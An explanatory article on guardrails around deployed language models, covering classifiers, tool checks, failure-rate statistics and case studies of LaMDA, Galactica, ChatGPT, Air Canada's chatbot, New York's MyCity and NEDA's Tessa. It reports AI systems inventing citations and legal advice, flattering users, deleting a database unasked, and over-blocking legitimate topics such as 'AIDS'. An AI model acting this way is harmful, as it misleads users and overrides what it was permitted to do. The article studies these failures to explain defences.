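# Guardrails for deployed language models, and how a production service differs from a research model

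## What guardrails are, and why a model is not yet a service

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a request, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots, coding assistants, and the automated agents that answer customer email all run on this loop. Guardrails are the checks and limits that an operator puts around such a model once people depend on it. Operators need them because a model can produce an answer that is fluent, and sometimes correct, but still unfit to send to the person who asked.

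Because a model draws its answer token by token, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a particular insult, or a working recipe for a poison, that product may be tiny, but it is seldom exactly zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), at the AI developer Anthropic, measured such risks in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They defined the "elicitation probability" of a request as the chance that one answer drawn for it shows some specified behaviour. For many requests, this was below 1% but above zero. Some of these requests drew a refusal nearly every time but occasionally drew usable instructions. An operator can make some answers to a given request impossible by cutting off the least likely tokens or always taking the likeliest one. This gives limited protection, because the next user will word the request differently.

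### Training the model and guarding it

Safety training is further training that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to make acceptable answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the training favors the kinds they rate highly. A guardrail is a check or limit outside the weights that blocks, changes or redirects the model's inputs, outputs or actions while the model is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between safeguards "baked into the model parameters" and external ones that act during deployment. "Safeguards" is the broader term and also covers access rules and after-the-fact review.

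*Position* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defined a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's input, its output or both and determines whether and how to intervene. Under this definition, a guardrail can do more than block an answer. For example, it can rewrite the answer until it is harmless.

Safety training is slow and expensive to repeat (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Context Injection*), and it may lag behind new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot change the weights, so guardrails are most of what it controls. However, anyone with a copy of the weights also gets the effects of safety training, but not the guardrails, which stay on the operator's servers.

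Neither is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes models' habit of pandering to users partly to human raters, who tend to reward answers that please them. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) argues for a separate runtime layer because automated jailbreaks have succeeded against safety-trained models. The standard answer is to combine protections so that one may work where another fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence in depth and warns that attackers can design an attack to break each layer in turn.

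Layers can also share a gap. Safety training is less effective in languages that are scarce in the training data. Llama Guard, a widely used open classifier, has limited coverage of Indian languages, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A harmful request in one of those languages may therefore meet two weak layers, and counting the layers would overstate the protection.

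### The path of one request

A fictional household goods shop runs its chat assistant on a rented model. A customer asks, "Which of your cleaning products must I never mix, and can I have my money back for the bleach?"

The input check comes first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the usual production order as a filter of fixed rules, which adds almost no delay, followed by a classifier. The classifier is a smaller model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. In the shop, the fixed rules might strip out a card number that the customer pasted in by mistake. The classifier handles harder cases, such as a question about mixing cleaning products, which could come from a careful parent or from someone who wants to make a toxic gas. In the scheme that Xu and colleagues tested, the outside checker either blocks the request or attaches a short risk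 report to it, so that the warning is part of the model's input when it answers.

Next, the service places the system prompt before the customer's message. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, for example that the assistant deals only with products and orders and that refunds above £50 go to staff. It is a soft limit because only the model's trained tendency to follow instructions enforces it.

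The model then drafts its answer, and it may also need to look up the order or issue the refund. *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for building agents out of small models, places checks at four points around each step: on the input, before a tool runs, after it returns, and on the output. The first check that fails stops the chain. Before the refund tool runs, a check can compare the amount with the £50 limit, which this time is written in code. After the order lookup, another check can scan the returned record, which might contain someone else's address or text that a stranger planted to steer the model.

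The output check is the last barrier before the customer. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a classifier compares each draft with lists of what the agent may and must not do. The forbidden list includes disclosure of confidential information and "hallucinated capabilities", meaning offers to do things the system cannot do. If the draft promises a replacement bottle by tomorrow but the assistant cannot arrange deliveries, the check should block it. The check works even if an attack has already manipulated the model, because it examines only the output. However, customers like to see words appear as the model produces them, so the operator must either check unfinished text or make people wait.

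Finally, the service logs the exchange. A chat service with millions of users can rarely have a person approve every answer, so people mostly review answers afterwards, either a sample or those that a check flagged. A useful log also records which version of the guardrail settings was live. Without that record, a reviewer who finds a bad answer from last month cannot tell whether a rule failed or did not yet exist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends treating guardrail settings as program code, with reviews, tests against known attacks and a change history.

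### The behaviour that guardrails target

Most of what operators try to prevent falls under a few headings:

- Dangerous help: a user asks how to grow a pathogen at home, and the model lays out the steps.
- Abuse and hate: a request for a joke about the neighbours returns a slur against their religion.
- False or unsupported statements: a legal assistant cites a judgment that no court ever gave.
- Leaks of personal data: one customer's question brings up another customer's address.
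- Answers outside the service's purpose or authority: a library's assistant recommends a dose of medicine.
- Harmful flattery: a user plans to put all their savings into a failing café, and the model calls the plan brilliant.
- Unauthorised actions: a coding agent, sent to fix one bug, deletes a database.

Banks, clinics and other regulated businesses add their own rules. People also disagree about what guardrails should cover. Dong and colleagues treat invented facts as a problem for guardrails and general accuracy as a problem for the model, but admit that the boundary is unclear.

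The best-known public list of hazards is the AILuminate standard from MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Version 1.4, the version given in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), has twelve categories. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists four kinds of crime: violent, non-violent, sex-related, and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight categories are indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, defamation, breaches of privacy, violations of intellectual property, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law. Maple and colleagues distinguish hazards, which are harmful results such as "indiscriminate weapons", from attacks, which are ways of getting those results, such as role-play. A tester can pair any attack with any hazard.

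MLCommons applies the benchmark only to single exchanges, one prompt and one response, and only to harm in the content of the response. The list therefore doesn't cover a model deleting a database, or flattery that builds up over weeks of conversation. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, notes that many organisations also keep their own lists. Two products that both advertise protection against "harmful content" may therefore block different things.

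The topic of a request seldom settles whether it is harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about the weaknesses of national plans against biological threats, which could help a student, a defender or an attacker. Liu and colleagues blame this problem, known as dual use, for two kinds of error. A classifier that reacts to the surface of a text blocks harmless requests (false positives) and lets through harmful ones because their wording sounds innocent (false negatives).

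For some rules, no guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves this for a model that can produce any finite text. It shows that an exact guard, one that makes neither kind of error, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. A list of banned phrases meets that condition, but a ban on false mathematical statements or on programs that would do harm when run does not, because no algorithm can settle every case. An exact guard for either ban would itself be such an algorithm, so none can exist. For rules of this kind, any guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

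This result has limits. Real services cap the length of their answers, and Amer and colleagues accept that exact enforcement is possible in principle when outputs are bounded. Their theorem also sets no minimum on the average error, so a guardrail may still be accurate enough for ordinary use. The advice that follows from the theorem is probably more useful. A rule about meaning or effect should state the error rate it tolerates for a specified kind of use and a specified adversary. A limit that must hold every time should apply to actions, since a monitor that sees each action before it happens can block every action on a list of harmful ones.

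### What changes on release

A research model is one that people study or test while knowing its limits, either inside a laboratory or after a release for research. A production service is a model that an operator offers to real users as a working product and is accountable for. Both can use the same weights. Internal deployment, where a developer's own staff use a model for practical work, falls between the two. EffGen has two ready-made settings, medium sensitivity for most internal use and high sensitivity for public-facing services.

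The first difference between a research model and a service is who uses it. A researcher who gets nonsense from a model records it as a finding, but a customer may take it as a statement from the company. Some users are hostile, and others are vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues reported that, in developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) describes the MLCommons benchmark as a test of prompts from both groups. The two groups need different protection. A filter for known attacks does not protect a person in distress who believes whatever the model tells them, because that person is not attacking the model.

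Another difference is volume. Jones and colleagues note that a safety test typically has hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs 3,000 test prompts and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. So the developer can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. If the true rate is one in a million and the service handles a billion messages a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. The 3,000-prompt test would still find no failures 99.7% of the time, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure.

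In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model to compare secret codes in a way that leaks no timing information. Two thousand runs typically showed no failure, either before or after the extra training, so they could not establish a failure rate or show whether the training had helped. Finding out by direct counting took a few hundred thousand runs. A small percentage in a published score is also hard to interpret by itself. MLCommons gives its top grade to systems with under 0.1% violating responses. A rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures in a billion messages if they were all like the benchmark's hazardous prompts, but most ordinary traffic is not hazardous and would produce fewer.

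The rule of three also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that testers can recognise a failure. Types of failure that nobody has seen yet are harder for developers to deal with. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derived a running upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure, so a developer can keep testing until the limit falls below a chosen threshold. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Either method gives a better basis for a release decision than simply finding no failures in testing, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

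At scale, even a guardrail with a low error rate can wrongly flag many harmless requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
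| 999,900 harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Of roughly 5,095 blocks, 95 are correct, which is under 2%. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, more than 99% of the same classifier's blocks would be correct. The figure is much lower in real traffic because harmful requests are rare there, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Laboratory data seldom have that rarity. For instance, 39% of the corpus that Liu and colleagues assembled to train their classifier is unsafe material. That mix is sensible for training, but it doesn't show how often the classifier's alarms will be correct in a live service.

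An operator can send the 5,095 flagged requests to a slower, more careful check, or accept more misses to reduce false alarms. The better choice depends on the harm a missed request could cause. Missing five requests for help with a weapon might matter far more than missing five requests for rude jokes. Amer and colleagues argue that wrong blocks can be a safety problem too, because a blocked answer may have contained a warning, such as the one the shop's customer wanted about what never to mix with bleach.

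Release also raises the question of who is liable when something goes wrong. In a laboratory, one organisation usually trains the model, runs it and reads the results. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the user, and anyone who retrains it or builds further software around it. The shop deployed an assistant whose weights it never saw. If the assistant gives dangerous advice, the cause might lie in the training, the shop's system prompt or a classifier from another supplier. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its reading of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that several parties share the responsibility. Legislators have begun to make their own distinctions between these roles.

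Last, deployments differ in whether the operator can correct a mistake. The shop can tighten a rule in an afternoon, switch off the refund tool, or go back to last week's settings, and its logs show which customers received the wrong answer. These steps can't undo harm already done, but they can keep the error from recurring. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control. As Bengio and colleagues note, anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the original guardrails, and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies.

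## Three research models meet the public in 2022: LaMDA, Galactica and ChatGPT

In 2022 Google, Meta and OpenAI each let outsiders try a language model it described as research or an experiment. Google opened LaMDA to small groups of people in stages. Meta put Galactica on an open web page and took it down within three days. Two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which soon had more users than most consumer products ever get. All three models made things up, so the launches offer a rough test of how much guardrails matter when a model is released.

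### LaMDA drafts several replies and sends one

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a family of conversational models that Google trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. The largest had 137 billion parameters, or weights. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described a system that treated whatever the model wrote first as a draft. It worked in four steps:

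1. The model generates several candidate replies to the same message.
2. The same model scores each candidate. Google had trained it on replies that paid raters had labelled for safety, sense, specificity and interest. To get a score, the system adds the name of a quality, such as "unsafe", after the reply and reads off the probability that the model gives to the desired rating. This is cheap, because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to read only a few more tokens.
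3. The system drops every candidate whose safety score falls below a threshold.
4. It ranks the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), and the user sees the winner.

LaMDA's order of steps matters, because it filters drafts for safety before ranking them by quality. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.9, and a witty insult scores 0.4 for safety and 0.95 on each of the other qualities, for a quality total of 4.75. A polite, dull draft might total 3.1. The insult would rank higher, but the safety filter removes it first. If Google had instead added safety to the quality total as one more term, enough wit could have outweighed a low safety score.

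LaMDA's own weights produce the scores, so this filtering is partly safety training. The rule that drops a reply is a guardrail because it belongs to the software around the model. Thoppilan and colleagues noted that the thresholds could vary by application, which would let an operator make a children's tutor stricter than a music recommender without retraining either.

To test safety, they used 1,458 conversational turns in which people had tried to provoke bad replies, and had raters check each answer against a list of safety objectives. They also measured groundedness, the share of replies making claims about the world that an authoritative source could support. For the largest model the results were:

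| Stage | Safety | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 88% | 57.9% |
| After tuning for quality and safety, with the filter on | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| After further training to use a search tool | 95.2% | 73.2% |

That reduces the number of unsafe replies on the provocative test from about 175 to about 70. Increasing the model's size alone had done little, since the untuned model with 2 billion parameters already scored 84.8%. The table can't show how much of the gain came from the filter, because Google also retrained the model on 800,000 turns of dialogue that the scorer had selected as good.

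LaMDA could use the search tool to check a draft before sending it. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career was ending when hers began. The model searched, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with a sourced remark about her training in Japanese flower arrangement. Even with the tool, more than a quarter of the replies that contained factual claims had no support.

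Thoppilan and colleagues called LaMDA a "recipe" that might eventually lead to production versions. They also admitted that most of their hostile testers found common problems and missed rare ones. Google released LaMDA cautiously. According to Quartz, thousands of employees tested the second version, and Google planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers next. In August 2022 Google began opening an app called AI Test Kitchen to small groups of Americans who had asked for access (SiliconANGLE, *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app*, 2022).

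When Google (2022) brought the app to New Zealand that October, it offered three demos instead of an open chat box. One described imaginary places, one broke a goal into subtasks, and one talked only about dogs. Google called the techniques that kept a conversation on its topic "guardrails". It also added filters for words and phrases that broke its policies, and said that these measures had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it". Its testers had found that the model sometimes failed to answer harmless prompts because it could not tell them from hostile ones. A model limited to one topic can still make mistakes, but its operator has far fewer kinds of mistake to prepare for.

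### Galactica goes online for three days

Meta released Galactica, a model for scientists, on 15 November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83% from 48 million papers and most of the rest from code and reference works. They wanted to test whether a small, carefully chosen collection could produce a better model than a scrape of the whole web.

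Galactica often outperformed other models on its developers' tests. The largest version, with 120 billion parameters, scored 68.2% on recalling equations, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3, OpenAI's general model. Galactica also showed less preference for stereotyped sentences, scoring 60.5 against GPT-3's 67.2 on a test where 50 means no preference. When given toxic prompts, it produced less abusive text than the other models tested.

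Galactica scored much worse on truthfulness. It chose the true answer to 26% of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which cover subjects such as health, law and finance. That beat the 21% of OPT, an earlier Meta model, but it is a poor result for a model meant to become an interface to scientific knowledge. Taylor and colleagues wrote that language models needed a layer to verify their output and that building one was "critical for production applications", and they listed it under future work.

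The public demo launched without that layer, and anyone could type anything into its text box. Meta had advertised that Galactica could write encyclopedia articles, so people asked for them. It produced a history of bears in space as readily as an article on a protein. For *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, a piece in Wikipedia's volunteer newsletter, JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) had Galactica write about the newsletter itself. It produced a fluent article in which the newsletter had supposedly begun in print. Another user got it to write papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, including a review of invented studies in which glass helped pigs gain weight.

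Vice reported that some of Galactica's references credited real scientists with papers that do not exist. Galactica made this error because Meta had trained it to predict a suitable citation for any passage, and it did so from its weights, without searching a library. The same process produced both real references and plausible but false ones. LaMDA, by contrast, had a search step that could catch false claims, although it missed some.

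The demo also refused too many queries. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", and Vice thought automated filters were the likely cause. If so, Galactica had a guardrail, but it blocked legitimate fields of research by name and failed to block text arguing for eating glass. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried the model on subjects he knew and called it dangerous, saying that every answer was "wrong or biased" but sounded authoritative.

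Meta took down Galactica's public demo on 17 November, but the model stayed available to researchers.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing" Galactica. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that he also argued it was a demo and a writing aid, like a driving assistant in a car. A year later Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica had been "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release, and that it fabricated less than other models. She thought the public's expectations had run too far ahead of the research. Meta pulled the demo so that people "were not misled into using it", and had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models.

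The claim of a low-key release is hard to accept. According to MIT Technology Review, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, Meta encouraged everyone to try the demo. Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, was more candid in comments that Willison (2023) quoted. He said an overstretched team of eight had released a "demo of a base model without checks", meaning a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team had relied on four disclaimers about false output, and had hoped to learn what scientists would ask a language model so that they could train the next one on those questions.

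Meta was more careful with its next model, Llama, in February 2023 and made researchers fill in a form to get it, but someone leaked the weights within a week.

### ChatGPT and the case for learning in public

OpenAI said it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to learn from users, as Taylor had wanted to do. OpenAI (2022) called the free service a "research preview" and described two main protections.

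One was safety training by reinforcement learning from human feedback, after a first round in which the model imitated sample conversations that trainers had written. A second model, trained to predict how people would rank answers, supplied the ratings. The other protection was a guardrail, a separate classifier called the Moderation API, which warned about or blocked certain kinds of unsafe content. OpenAI said that it expected both false positives and false negatives. (Later classifiers, such as the ones Anthropic built against help with weapons, came with measured rates for both.)

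Neither protection checked facts. OpenAI listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among the limitations and gave three reasons training had not removed them. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth for deciding which answers to reward. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Human-written examples could also mislead the model, because the right answer for it depends on what it has learned. If a trainer writes down a date the model hasn't learned, the example may teach the model to supply a date anyway.

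OpenAI released ChatGPT in this state under an approach it called iterative deployment. The argument is roughly that a developer can't list in advance everything that will go wrong, because it can't imagine everything people will ask. Real use exposes those failures, and a developer that releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, can learn from the failures while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI said that experience with GPT-3 and Codex, its programming model, had shaped ChatGPT's protections. It asked users to report bad answers and content blocked by mistake, with a contest for up to $500 in credits, and was especially interested in harm that might arise when nobody was attacking the system.

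That last request is the best part of the argument, because hostile testers are good at finding what hostile people do but less likely to find out what happens when an anxious person asks an ordinary question badly. After a year of testing LaMDA internally, Google similarly said that outside feedback was the most helpful next step.

Relying on user reports after release has two difficulties. The first is that users catch some failures much better than others. Anyone can report an insult, but a person who believes a false answer has no reason to report it, and a made-up article about bears in space is easier to spot than a wrong drug interaction. The second is speed. Google opened LaMDA to a limited number of people at a time, so it could stop between groups. OpenAI's stages were successive models, and almost nothing limited how many people used ChatGPT within its stage. VentureBeat put its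 audience at an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months, and 100 million weekly users after a year. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT as a research preview, but by February 2023, when it began to sell a $20 monthly subscription, ChatGPT was a production service by any sensible definition.

### Whether guardrails made the difference

Guardrails partly explain why ChatGPT survived and Galactica, which had almost none, failed. ChatGPT was trained to refuse some requests, while Galactica would continue nearly any text a user began. The risk of a chatbot without such limits was already clear from Microsoft's Tay, which was posting racist messages on Twitter within 24 hours of its release in 2016. If ChatGPT had written essays praising antisemitism on request, as Galactica did, it might well have been withdrawn quickly too.

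But the main complaint about Galactica was that it presented falsehoods as science, and ChatGPT also presented falsehoods with confidence. If Meta had used OpenAI's moderation classifier on Galactica, it would probably have stopped the antisemitic essays. It would have passed the text about bears in space and the invented references, because the words in a false citation are not unsafe. A check that each cited paper existed would have helped much more, and neither company had one. LaMDA also fits the theory poorly, because it had the most elaborate published protections of the three and Google still would not open it to everyone.

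Galactica's claims of authority explain more of its reception. Meta offered it as a model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", and it answered with papers and encyclopedia entries. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, suggested in a comment collected by The Algorithmic Bridge that Meta should not have named it after the Encyclopedia Galactica unless it was good enough to trust. The name and format also drew expert critics, who tested it on their own subjects and saw the errors at once. Many of ChatGPT's first users asked for poems and parody Bible verses, for which accuracy hardly matters. When they asked for facts, they could question a doubtful answer in the next message.

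Pineau's explanation, which was about expectations, overlaps with this one. Disclaimers alone can't set the right expectations, because Galactica had four. JPxG and colleagues noted that the warning came at the bottom of a long account of how good the site was. OpenAI's warnings better matched what it was offering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of ChatGPT that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now", in a post that BGR quoted. Many people relied on it anyway, but OpenAI had not promised them a reference work.

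The company's reputation mattered too, most plainly at Google. In December 2022, when employees asked whether Google had missed its chance, executives answered that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in its other products. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022) contrasted Google with startups that had little to lose. Meta also had a large reputation to protect, and had already lost some goodwill in August, when its chatbot BlenderBot made offensive and untrue statements in public. OpenAI was far less well known outside the field.

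Three launches are too few to separate these causes cleanly, because the models, companies and audiences all differed. But ChatGPT had two advantages that Galactica lacked. Most likely, its guardrails and safety training prevented the kind of scandal that ends a demo in a day, and the modest claims made for it left people more tolerant of errors the guardrails missed.

### "Research preview" in 2025 and 2026

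OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a "research preview", a free service whose users were helping to find its faults. Companies have since used the label for products they sell. In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, as a research preview for American subscribers who paid $200 a month. Anthropic used the label in February 2025 for Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs software, and in August for a browser extension that it first offered to 1,000 subscribers. In January 2026 it did the same for Cowork, which lets Claude read and change files in folders that the user chooses.

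In these launches, "research preview" has meant roughly that the product is early, that access may be limited, and that the company expects faults it hasn't yet found. It has not meant that the users are researchers or that the work is a trial run. Someone who used Claude Code on a company's software on launch day was changing the real software. A reader can ignore a false paragraph from a chatbot, but an agent may have deleted a file or sent a message before anyone notices its mistake.

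## Advice chatbots for an airline, a city and an eating disorder charity

Visitors to an organisation's website treat its chatbot's answers as the organisation's own statements. Between 2022 and 2026, chatbots caused problems for an airline, a city government and a charity by giving advice that was wrong for the people asking. The chatbots were polite and produced no slurs or instructions for making weapons, so an ordinary content filter would have passed nearly all of their advice. Off-the-shelf filters have since shown similar gaps in tests on financial services.

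### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the airline's own page, which excluded requests made after the trip. The exchange is recorded in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

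Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back for about C$1,640, applied for the refund within a week, and was still emailing the airline in February. An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the refund.

The legal question was whether the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that the airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare would apply.

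Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and called it "remarkable". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that it had not explained why its page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

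The case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. ChatGPT had not yet been released at the time, so the program may well have picked from prewritten replies, in which case a person wrote the mistake. The airline also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it did not file.

The guardrail that fits Air Canada's error is grounding, which means tying each answer to text the operator has approved. In a service built on a language model, software searches the approved documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to answer only from them. A check then compares the draft with the passages and holds back any statement they don't support. This check would probably have caught the error, because the reply contradicted the page it linked to. The airline could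 also have shown customers the relevant paragraph of its policy instead of generating an answer.

The check adds some computing and a short wait to every answer. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since employees have to keep a single correct version of each policy and handle the questions that the approved text doesn't settle.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City had part of this arrangement. In October 2023 it launched a chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's AI service, as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Five months later, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) showed that the answers often contradicted city law. The reporters had asked the kind of question that a shopkeeper or landlord might ask, without trying to trick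 the chatbot. The minimum wage error in the table comes from Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break*.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| Can a landlord turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare cases |
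| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 from 2024 |

The 2,000 official pages were not enough to keep the answers in line with the law. The search step can miss the right passage, and even when it finds it, the model can write something different. The wage figure was out of date, so it may have come from an old page or from the model's training data.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, saying that his staff would fix the problems and that technology had to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks". OpenAI had made much the same argument for releasing ChatGPT, but the argument is weaker for legal advice from a city. If a restaurant owner follows the chatbot's advice and keeps the tips, the waiters lose the money, but they never see the conversation and so can't report the error. Kevin Kim, Adams's commissioner for small business services, had seen the danger. He said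 "That can't happen to government" at a panel that March, alluding to the Air Canada case.

The city's main immediate repair was a stronger disclaimer. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the page now told visitors to double-check the answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Apparently nobody had put the disclaimer into the model's instructions. The reporters also twice asked an identically worded question about withholding rent and got two quite different answers, neither of which matched the one a tenant lawyer had received. Testers can easily miss this kind of inconsistency if they ask each question only once.

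A limit on topics could have prevented most of the harm. The chatbot could have helped people find forms, permits and office hours, and answered any question about wages, tips or tenants with a link to the official page or a phone number. The city later narrowed what the chatbot would answer, but its notice still invited any "NYC government question", which covers a great deal of law. A strict limit would make the chatbot less useful, because it would probably exclude the questions business owners most want answered.

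Handing a question over to a person keeps more of the service's value, but only if someone is available to answer. *Developing and evaluating an AI-assisted chatbot for promotion and tenure guidance* reports that medical faculty who tried out a chatbot on promotion rules wanted links to the source documents and the name of a support contact whenever the tool could not answer. The developers' first platform could not provide these, so they moved to another.

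The easiest precaution would have been a test before launch. Lawyers could have written questions with known answers, and staff could have asked the chatbot each one several times. Reporters found the errors by asking plain questions, so a few days of testing would probably have found them too.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000 and that the cost of upkeep was unknown. By 4 February, after more than two years of testing, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

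### Tessa before and after its upgrade

Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), started with much better evidence behind it. University researchers built it to deliver a prevention programme called Body Positive in an introduction and eight conversations. It chose its replies from lines the researchers had written. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that by design "it couldn't go off the rails".

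The team also ran a randomised trial, published as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. At the end of the six-month follow-up, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly further in the chatbot group, by 0.19 standard deviations. That group also had about twice the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Overall symptoms had improved more in the chatbot group at three months, but the difference was gone by six. The chatbot had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or the belief that thinness is ideal. These are modest benefits compared with no help at all, and the trial did not compare Tessa with a human counsellor.

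Prewritten lines did not by themselves make Tessa safe. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team read Tessa's conversations every month for six months, including 52,129 comments from users. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated the user on the hard work. Because every reply was a fixed line, the team could replace the bad one and know that it would not come back. The reading took at most 60 hours. Chan and colleagues advised continuing it even after a program was final, since any later change might introduce new faults.

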